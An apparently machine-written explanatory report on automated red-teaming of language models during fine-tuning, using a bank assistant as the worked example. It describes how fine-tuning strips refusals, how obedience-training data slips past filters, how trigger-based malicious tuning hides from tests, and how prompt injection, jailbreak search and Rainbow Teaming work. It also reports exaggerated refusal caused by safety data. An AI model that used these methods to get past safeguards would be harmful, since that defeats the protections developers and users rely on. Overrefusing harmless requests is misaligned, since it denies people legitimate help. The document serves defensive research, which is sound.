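# Automated red-teaming of language models during fine-tuning, and the guardrails built from its results

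## What fine-tuning, red-teaming and guardrails are

Automated red-teaming uses software, usually another language model, to search for inputs that make a language model break its safety or security rules. Developers do much of this work during fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, because fine-tuning can weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They then retrain the model on the successful attacks or use them to build guardrails, which are separate components that screen the model's inputs, outputs and actions.

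### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Pre-training on a large body of text gives these numbers their first useful values. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then run and modify these open-weight models. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in a training run, and a team can test each checkpoint as a separate model.

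Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and those answers, and *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) gives this as the standard objective. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so it is about 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and about 0.11 when it is 0.9. Reinforcement learning does not need reference answers. The model writes its own answers, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring program was trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

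Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so many teams train a low-rank adapter instead. This technique, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and adds a pair of small matrices, B and A, to each layer. A layer that multiplied its input x by a weight matrix W₀ now computes W₀x + BAx, and training changes only B and A. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in W₀. B usually begins as all zeros, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes, so the adapter has no effect until training starts. After training, developers can add the product BA to W₀ and run the result like any other model. Although the adapter is small, it can also change the model's behavior on subjects outside the tuning data.

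Models learn to refuse through the same two kinds of training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method. In the supervised stage, developers attach the relevant safety policy to a prompt, have a reasoning model answer it, and use a judge model to discard unsafe answers. They then fine-tune on the prompt and answer with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, OpenAI rewarded its older models for correctly refusing or complying. For GPT-5, the reward is instead the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A detailed but dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 therefore gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is, while a safe general answer can get a higher reward than a bare refusal.

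The reason for the change also explains why attacks on refusals work. The older model o3 fully answered a technical question when the wording was neutral but refused when it was slightly more malicious, although both versions asked for the same information. This kind of refusal depends on wording and apparent intent, which an attacker can control.

### Attacks and defences

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word a little more broadly, for "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards", which also covers bypassing the classifiers around the model.

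In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions from an untrusted source that it reads while working, against the wishes of its user or developer. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives the example of a third party who plants an instruction in an email, a web page or a code repository to trick the model into uploading sensitive data to an outside server. The user in this case is likely to be the victim rather than the attacker.

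*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the three parts of automated red-teaming. An attacker model writes test inputs, the target model replies to each, and a classifier picks out the inputs that led to a harmful reply. The classifier, called the judge, may be a language model or something as simple as a short program that looks for social security numbers. The judge stands in for a written definition of success, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on comparing red-teaming results, says such stand-ins are often highly imperfect.

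After an attack succeeds, developers can change the model's weights to remove the failure, which is called model repair. They can also add a guardrail, such as a classifier, rule, policy or permission check, which leaves the weights unchanged. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, monitor both user inputs and model outputs, and the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

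Usage of the word "guardrail" varies. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) uses "safety guardrails" both for the refusals trained into GPT-4 and for separate tools such as Llama Guard, a model that classifies user inputs and model responses. In this report, "guardrail" refers only to things outside the model's weights, not to trained refusals.

### Two rates

Attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If an attacker model sends 200 attacks to a chatbot and the judge counts 14 as successful, the rate is 7%.

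Many researchers count goals instead of attempts, which gives a different figure from the same data. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which a goal counts as reached if any of up to K responses passes the judge, and the rate is the share of goals reached. If the 200 attacks were ten tries at each of 20 goals, and the 14 successes fell on five of those goals, the rate would be 25%. Counting by goal also raises the rate when attackers make more tries, even if no single try is more effective. An attack with a 1% chance of success per independent try has about a 60% chance (1 − 0.99⁹⁰) of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. OpenAI instead averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts. A reader cannot compare two rates without knowing which count each developer used.

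The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a guardrail blocks. If customers send 10,000 ordinary questions and the guardrail blocks 30, the rate is 0.3%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later Anthropic system refused 0.05% of production traffic, or five requests in 10,000. That figure includes requests that deserved blocking, so the false-positive rate is unlikely to be higher. The attack success rate should be read alongside the false-positive rate, because a guardrail that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

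### History

Red-teaming began in the 1960s, in the United States military's Cold War simulations of Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). In the classic study of people attacking language models, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 American crowdworkers to talk an AI assistant into behaving badly. They gathered 38,961 attacks on four types of model at three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Only the models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew. Models whose prompts contained examples of good conduct were no harder to attack than plain ones, which contradicted the team's earlier results on fixed tests. At each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies,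 and the team used these choices to train a scoring model, which it then used to make its safer models.

Perez and colleagues, at DeepMind, had removed that dependence a few months earlier by using one language model to attack another. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the attacks. It produced 500,000 questions from a one-line prompt, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew a reply that the judge classed as offensive. Reinforcement learning pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions at that setting contained the word "invisible", so most of the attacks repeated one trick. This experiment first showed the trade-off between the success rate of attacks and their diversity. Later systems use the results directly to improve a defence. OpenAI trains its production models on attacks from GPT-Red, and *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety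 Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anthropic's Anvil, which uses Claude to search for jailbreaks and design better safeguards.

### The loop, with a bank as the example

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about cards, loans and transfers. Its machine-learning engineers download an open-weight model and train an adapter on past conversations, saving checkpoints as they go. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, Aracan (2026) describes a similar case, in which a team has just deployed an internal chatbot built on an open-weight model. Aracan then turns to garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner from NVIDIA.

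The bank's red team, which may be its own security staff or an outside firm, runs an attacker model against the checkpoints. The team has to choose goals that matter to a bank, such as getting the assistant to reveal another customer's balance, promise a loan the bank has not approved, or obey an instruction hidden in an uploaded document. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) also use a banking chatbot as their example in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*. They argue that attacks from outside the domain distort the success rate, and propose a separate score for them. They add that the rate may differ from one session to the next, so the red team should average over several runs.

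A judge model then marks each reply against the red team's definition of success, and a compliance officer checks a sample by hand. An analyst groups the failures, because 14 successful attacks may have only two or three causes. Perez and colleagues automated this step by averaging the word vectors in each failing question and sorting the questions into 100 clusters. They could use the offensive replies to suggest training examples to remove, changes to the chatbot's prompt and phrases to block.

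For each group, the engineers and the product owner choose between repairing the model and adding a guardrail. If the assistant promises loans too freely, further fine-tuning may fix it. If it follows hidden instructions, a permission check that stops it from moving money without the customer's confirmation is probably safer, since the check works even when the model fails. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a paper on a guardrail that updates itself in production, sorts existing feedback methods by what they change. According to the paper, some accumulate rules, which a new kind of attack may not match, and some keep a memory of past attacks, which works poorly against variants. Others retrain the guardrail or update the protected model itself.

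Before release, testers who did not build the fix try it on attacks that were not used to build it and on ordinary customer questions. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk on one such guardrail, gives a release rule that a bank could adopt, under which a retrained version ships only if its detection rate holds and its false positives stay within a set limit. The bank's risk manager applies the rule and approves the release. After release, operations staff watch live traffic for attacks that got through and customers who were wrongly blocked, and report both to the engineers. The cycle repeats whenever the bank changes the model, the adapter or the tools the assistant can use.

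Software can already do several of these jobs at once. Skye and Eam gave a coding agent, GPT 6.1 Sol, a version of the open-weight model Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed, and told the agent to make it safer while keeping it useful. Over 12 hours, the agent wrote its own training examples, trained a series of candidates, each with a fresh adapter, and tested them on 338 questions, with a different model grading the answers. They held back another 337 questions, which the agent could use only after committing to a final candidate.

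## How fine-tuning weakens safety training, and how a model is tested while it is tuned

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as a bank's past conversations, can unintentionally weaken its safety training because it changes the same weights that the model's refusals depend on. In published measurements, some models lost none of their safety training, while at the other extreme a model answered more than 80% of harmful requests. Much of this variation seems to come from how many weights the engineers changed, how much they changed them, and what data they used. Because published results can't tell a team how much safety its own model will lose, the team has to test the model's checkpoints.

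### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) defined the problem in its standard form in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They gathered 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of the 330 replies that scored 5. They tested Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned through OpenAI's paid service.

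Fine-tuning on harmful data removed most of the refusals. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs (passes over the data) on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with 100. The training examples did not overlap with the test instructions, so the models had generalised from the examples to other harmful requests.

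Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage, but a developer could do it by accident. One epoch on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. A similar dataset, Dolly, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Higher learning rates, which make each weight change larger, and smaller batches, which average each change over fewer examples, generally weakened safety further, but more epochs did not always do so. Safety weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, which matters to a bank concerned mostly with fraud.

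### Measurements on newer models

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the harmless-data experiment on two later open-weight models, using Qi and colleagues' benchmark and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Their smallest runs used 100 examples from Alpaca for five epochs. When they tuned all the weights, this took only 25 weight updates. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe reply.

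| Model and method | Before tuning | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapter | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, adapter | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

The figures for full tuning need caution because the same runs also reduced Llama's general ability. Its score on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, which is little better than guessing. An engineer watching general ability would probably have rejected those models before anyone tested their safety. The Llama adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it still scored 65.3% on MMLU but answered almost half of the harmful prompts.

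Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) measured safety and task accuracy at every epoch in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained adapters for four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and asked each checkpoint 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common. By the fifth epoch, when task accuracy was usually at its highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer, and only the smallest model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, had become more harmful on average.

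An earlier study from the same institute, Canada's National Research Council, found no such recovery. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on Alpaca and Dolly. Harmfulness rose sharply, then kept rising or stayed high through all five epochs. The two studies used different datasets, different judges and mostly different models, so it is hard to say which difference explains why their results disagree.

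*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on ordinary harmless examples reduced safety only slightly in three Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Safety fell seriously when the data trained a model to answer harmless requests that it had at first refused.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents, which act through tools such as email or a file system. Safety here mostly means carrying out a legitimate request without causing harm, such as deleting important files when a user asks for more disk space. Plaut trained four open-weight models first for safety and then for helpfulness, and they kept 84% of the safety gain after the second stage. Plaut presents this as a new axis of analysis that does not contradict the results on chat models.

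Newly added safety training fared much worse in a chat setting. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness score of one model, to which researchers had just added safety training, from 0.09 to 0.83. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had only its developer's safety training, stayed at 0.12 under the same treatment. A bank that adds safety training to a model and then tunes it again may therefore lose the added training first.

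Nearly all these models are small by current standards. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones behave in the same way.

### Why refusals weaken

A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the opening of a reply, such as an apology or an agreement, usually determines whether the rest refuses or answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training acts mainly on these opening tokens. If so, fine-tuning can turn a refusal into an answer by shifting only a few probabilities. The paper proposes a fine-tuning objective that protects the opening tokens from such shifts.

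Guo and colleagues tested this dependence by making each reply begin with a refusal phrase, without changing any weights. The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one tuned model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The opening tokens clearly matter a great deal, but the second model still answered about a third of the harmful prompts. Developers may also be able to train refusals that extend past the opening tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each successive token of an unsafe reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a staged schedule.

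A different explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view and reports that attack success rates rose in LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B after tuning on school mathematics, sentiment labels and code. Fraser and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new material from that of training itself by having a model answer the questions in the tuning set and then training it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, which suggests that unfamiliar content or style causes most of the increase.

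A tuned model may not have completely forgotten how to refuse. When Guo and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of a tuned model, they found that a refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but a compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of refusal's original lead over compliance. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token in any model. The speed of recovery is better evidence, since a model that had completely lost the ability to refuse would probably need more safety examples to relearn it. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000.

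Fine-tuning may also weaken safety because the task data resembles examples of harmful compliance. Earlier researchers had ranked harmless examples by how closely the weight changes they cause resemble those caused by harmful examples, and blamed the loss of safety on the top-ranked examples. Guo and colleagues trained on the 100 lowest-ranked examples in such a ranking. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples, and it reached 66.7% for the lowest-ranked examples under a second ranking method. Such similarity makes the loss of safety worse but is not necessary for it.

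Wang and colleagues define the overlap by the model's behaviour instead. If a model would refuse a harmless request but the training data answer it helpfully, training pushes the model towards answering, just as harmful data would. They found that this push carried over to harmful requests only if it was large and the model could not fit the data by relying on a superficial feature of the prompts. In one comparison, the starting model refused 91% of the prompts in one dataset and 94% in another. Attacks succeeded 69% of the time after tuning on the first dataset and 5% of the time after tuning on the second, whose prompts had such a feature.

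A bank's data could easily contain harmless questions that a cautious model refuses, since customers ask how card skimming works or why a transfer looked like money laundering. Before training, the engineers can run the starting model on the tuning questions and count its refusals. A high count is a reason to test early, but it does not predict how much safety the model will lose, given the gap between 69% and 5%.

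### Safety examples in the tuning data

One remedy is to add refusals to the tuning data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many are enough. They added 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions with safe replies to 20,000 Alpaca instructions, and trained adapters for LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the data, made harmful replies much less common without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. Training on harmful requests phrased as questions gave less protection against harmful instructions than training on requests phrased as instructions.

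The safety examples also caused exaggerated refusal. With 2,000 of them, the model responded with unwarranted caution to more than half of 50 safe test prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" It had apparently learned to react to words that often occur in harmful requests.

Bianchi and colleagues added safety training to LLaMA, which had none. Qi and colleagues used the same safety examples to protect GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already refused harmful requests. Mixing the examples into the Alpaca data lowered the model's harmfulness rate after tuning from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% it had before tuning, and 1,000 examples worked no better than 250. Guo and colleagues reduced the rate to 0% with far fewer examples by training on them after the harmless data. MMLU scores stayed about the same, but the method should also be tested on harmless requests that resemble harmful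 ones, in case the model has started to refuse those too.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts such look-alikes into the training data. The researchers take harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, for example because they use role-play or a hypothetical framing, and draw four replies to each from the model. If at least one reply is not a refusal, they use it as the training answer. This method is in tension with Wang and colleagues' finding, because it also trains a model to answer requests it sometimes refuses. The effect should be small, however, since the 8-billion-parameter model in the study refused these requests only 17.5% of the time.

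### Choosing and testing checkpoints

The bank's red team first tests the model before tuning. It should use the same judge, sampling settings and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that it will use in later tests. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate before tuning ranged from 0% to 5.5%, which they attributed to differences in the system prompts. The team also should not assume that the starting model is safe, since all 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested as agents scored poorly on safety.

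The simplest schedule tests the model at set step counts. Early checkpoints should be closer together than late ones, because Guo and colleagues saw refusals collapse within 25 updates and Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the most harm in the first two epochs. If the bank has 20,000 conversations and the batch size is 64, an epoch takes about 313 steps. The team might test after 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps and then at the end of each epoch.

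A team can also run a cheap check often and save the full tests for when the check moves. One candidate is the loss on a stored set of safe replies, which needs neither generated text nor a judge. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compares each example with the starting model:

Δᵢ = ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ₀)

Here ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy loss on safe reply i, θ₀ is the starting weights, and θ is the weights at the checkpoint. A positive Δᵢ means tuning has made the safe reply less likely. The paper warns against relying on the average. Suppose the loss rises by 2.0 on five of 100 safe replies and stays the same on the rest. The average rises by only 0.1, but if ℓᵢ adds up the loss over the whole reply, each of those five replies has become about seven times less likely (e² ≈ 7.4). An alarm that counts the examples above a limit would catch them.

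*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how far the weights themselves have drifted in directions linked to unsafe behaviour. A team can use signals like these to decide when to test, but they cannot replace the test. For example, the model may become less likely to produce a stored refusal only because it now refuses in different words.

At each chosen checkpoint, the team runs a regression suite, which is a fixed set of prompts. For the bank, it would include past failures, harmful requests, harmless questions that look risky and a sample of ordinary banking tasks. The team also runs new attacks generated by an attacker model, because *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) found that fixed prompt sets substantially underestimate the remaining risk. If a new attack works, the team should also try it on the starting model to find out whether tuning caused the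 weakness.

Someone should also read a sample of the replies, because scores alone can make a loss of ability look like a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models tuned on multiple-choice or yes/no questions answered harmful questions with a single word or letter too, and that the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

The team continues training if harm has not risen by more than chance would explain and the task score is still improving. If harm has risen by more than that, the engineers can return to the last good checkpoint and change the training, for example by lowering the learning rate, training an adapter instead of every weight, rewriting the answers in the model's own style, or adding a few dozen safety examples. If the task score has already levelled off, they have little reason to continue, and the earlier checkpoint becomes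 the candidate for release. Continuing to train in the hope that safety will recover is risky, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw a recovery but Fraser and colleagues did not.

### Why failures vanish and return

A failure found at one checkpoint may disappear by the next without anyone fixing it, partly because the weights keep changing. If refusal and compliance signals compete inside the model, as Guo and colleagues suggest, a small change in the weights can switch its response to a borderline prompt from refusal to compliance, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues tracked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over 300 steps and found that, on one of their datasets, harmful compliance rose early and then largely declined.

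Chance is another reason. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get different replies. Fraser and colleagues twice sent the same tuned model a prompt asking for abuse of a group of students. The model rebuked the user the first time and produced xenophobic remarks the second. If an attack works on 20% of tries and the team tries it once per checkpoint, it will succeed at one checkpoint and fail at the next 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8), even if the model has not changed. With ten tries at each checkpoint, the chance that the attack works at least once at a given checkpoint rises from 20% to 89%.

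A later stage of training can also remove a weakness. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) compared successive checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model complied with harmful requests more often when examples of harmless compliance were added to a prompt that already contained harmful ones. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, the added examples no longer had this effect. A team that tested only the supervised checkpoint might have spent time on a problem that the next stage would fix. The prompt should still go into the regression suite, because later tuning can bring the weakness back.

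### Telling a real change from noise

Suppose the starting model fails on 10 of 500 attack prompts and a checkpoint fails on 30 of 500. The failure rates are 2% and 6%, and the pooled rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If the two samples are independent, the usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.06 − 0.02) / √(0.04 × 0.96 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 3.2

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about once in 800 comparisons, so the team can treat it as real. A suite of this size is worse at detecting smaller changes. A rise from 10 failures to 20 doubles the failure rate but gives a z of only about 1.85, just under the usual threshold of 1.96.

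A regression suite gives both models the same 500 prompts, so the samples are not independent. McNemar's test suits this case because it uses only the prompts whose result changed. If b prompts failed only at the checkpoint and c failed only at the start, then z = (b − c)/√(b + c). If all ten old failures persist and 20 new ones appear, b is 20, c is 0 and z is about 4.5. If the ten old failures all disappear and 30 new ones appear, z is about 3.2. The paired test is usually more sensitive, and it also gives the team a list of newly failing prompts to read.

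A model that passes 300 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing all 300 tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and 300 rewordings of one attack are closer to a single test.

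Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a team compares 20 checkpoints with the starting model, each at the 5% level, it would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm if the comparisons were independent and nothing had changed. The team can guard against this by testing each checkpoint at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20), which raises the threshold for z to about 3.0. The rise from 10 failures to 30 still exceeds that threshold.

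A real difference between two models may not come from the change that the engineers made. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models five times with different random seeds, which alter details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama model tuned on Dolly for four epochs answered 73% of 440 harmful prompts with one seed and 82% with another. If each figure came from one pass through the prompts, that gap is unlikely to be sampling noise (z is about 3.2). An engineer who had switched datasets between those two runs would have attributed the gap to the data. Engineers therefore need several runs of each training recipe to compare two recipes. They don't need several runs to decide whether to release a particular checkpoint, because customers will use only that checkpoint.

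### When a company tunes models for its customers

OpenAI and other companies let customers upload a dataset and get back a tuned model that stays on the company's servers. The company has to look for malicious customers as well as accidental damage to safety training. It can screen the data, test the tuned model and monitor its use. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites OpenAI and Microsoft as companies that test tuned models. These measures may be working against accidental damage. When Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o mini on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets through OpenAI's service, the model became less harmful, and a safety evaluation appeared in the job's log. They could not tell whether OpenAI had intervened during the tuning or afterwards.

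Screening training data works best when the data are openly harmful, and even then it needs a capable filter. Qi and colleagues tuned models on 100 harmful instructions. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the instructions, while their GPT-4 judge flagged all 100 examples. They also wrote ten examples that contained nothing toxic but trained the model to be obedient. None of the filters they tried caught these, and the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0% to 87.3%. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues found that screening the training data is not enough on its own, because data that look harmless can still teach harmful behaviour.

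A standard test of the tuned model has a similar gap, because some malicious tuning shows its effect only when the user's message contains a particular trigger or code. Otherwise the model looks fairly safe. The company can also inspect the weights. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) looks for signs of harmful tuning in the changes between checkpoints. The researchers trained matched pairs of models on the same harmful prompts and harmless examples, in the same order and with the same seed. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. This control is important because a detector that reacted to harmful topics alone would also flag customers who had added safety examples.

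Egler and colleagues used an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 to do all of the testing. The agent can read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, run a benchmark of harmful prompts and write code. It guesses what the data might teach, tests the guess on the tuned model and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of 13 tuned models, eight malicious and five benign. With all its tools and a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it caught 56.2% of the malicious cases. It caught 19.4% with only the benchmark and 23.1% with only the training data.

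The 1% false-positive rate is uncertain because it represents a single false alarm in 100 audits of benign models, and those audits covered only five tuning jobs. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the fully equipped agent's detection rate dropped to 6.2%. Detection improved when a second agent reviewed ten audits, each limited to reading the data and questioning the models. This approach caught 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

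Even if the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, most alarms would be false at a company where malicious jobs are rare. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would flag about 56 of them and 999 benign jobs, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be malicious. A company could use the agent to choose jobs for human review, but not to ban customers automatically.

Some of the high scores for benign jobs were accurate. A model the researchers tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its replies were not very coherent. A model like this needs repair even though the customer did nothing wrong.

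## How attacks are generated automatically

Automated attack generation is a search problem. The attacker program looks for inputs that a real attacker could send and that lead the model to produce replies the judge scores as high as possible. The developer also needs the inputs to differ from one another, because variations of one trick reveal only one weakness.

### The search objective

For a set of n attacks, X = {x₁, …, xₙ}, one way to write the goal is:

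maximise (1/n) Σᵢ E[J(xᵢ, T(xᵢ))] + λ·D(X), with every xᵢ in C

T(xᵢ) is the target's reply to attack xᵢ, and J is the judge's score for that reply, from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). E is the average over repeated replies. D(X) measures the diversity of the attack set from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much attack success the developer will give up for more diversity. C is the set of inputs a real attacker controls. For the bank's assistant, C includes chat messages and uploaded documents but not the system prompt.

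Suppose ten rewordings of one trick succeed 90% of the time and have a diversity of 0.1, while ten unrelated attacks succeed 60% of the time and have a diversity of 0.8. The rewordings score higher when the diversity weight λ is 0 (0.9 to 0.6), but the unrelated attacks score higher when λ is 0.5 (1.0 to 0.95). Without a diversity term, a search that has found one good trick gains nothing from finding a second, so it can keep producing versions of the first. Researchers call this mode collapse, and the "invisible" questions from Perez and colleagues' attacker are an example.

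### Fixed probe libraries

The method that needs the least computation replays known attacks instead of searching for new ones. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) presents a scanner modelled on the tools that security staff use to probe computer networks. The user connects it to a model or to a whole application. Each probe sends prompts that test for one kind of weakness, and a detector, such as a keyword search or a classifier, checks the replies. Optional components called buffs alter the prompts before they are sent, for example by paraphrasing or translating them. The user gets a full log, a separate list of successful attacks and a failure rate for each probe.

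NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes and a default of five replies per prompt. At that setting, a probe with 1,000 prompts needs 5,000 replies from the target model, but most probes don't need an attacker model.

A fixed library covers only attacks someone has already thought of, and Derczynski and colleagues call audits that follow a set plan brittle. They also warn that defenders may aim to score well on known weaknesses without caring whether the defence generalises. According to garak's *FAQ*, scores from different probes share no common scale, so a 90% pass rate on one and 70% on another do not show which weakness is worse. A library is still a good source of prompts for a regression suite.

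Some tools add new tests automatically. garak includes an attacker model trained on conversations that led other models to fail. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a memory of earlier results to choose attacks and keeps adding new types. Srivastava and colleagues cite ASTRAL, a system that generates tests to fill gaps in coverage and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test suites did.

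### Attackers that revise after each reply

An attacker model can also start from a single goal and write a prompt for it, then use the target's reply and the judge's score to write a better one. It repeats this until a prompt works or it reaches its limit on attempts. PAIR and TAP are well-known methods of this kind. Each attempt takes one call each to the attacker, the target and the judge, so 20 attempts take about 60 calls. At best, they produce a working attack for that one goal.

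*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person has to write each goal, so the human effort grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The attacks also tend to resemble one another, since each is a revision of the last.

### Quality-diversity search

Rainbow Teaming builds diversity into the search. It sorts attacks into a grid, with ten risk categories such as fraud along one side and ten attack styles such as role play along the other, and searches for the most effective attack in each cell. It compares each attack only with others in the same cell, so one very good trick cannot take over the whole set. The grid serves the same purpose as λ and D in the earlier formula.

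In each round, the program picks a random attack from the grid and a different cell to fill, favoring cells with weak attacks. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's risk category and then its style. The program discards the result if it shares too many words with the original. Otherwise, the target replies to the new attack, and a judge compares this reply with the reply to the cell's current attack. The program then stores the attack that drew the more harmful reply in the cell.

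After 2,000 rounds, Samvelyan and colleagues had 100 attacks for each target model. GPT-4 rated about 92% of them successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it ignored stored attacks or rewrote them only within their own cells, so moving ideas between cells seems to help. It also found more jailbreaks than PAIR on a benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours, using 1,000 prompts to PAIR's 2,000.

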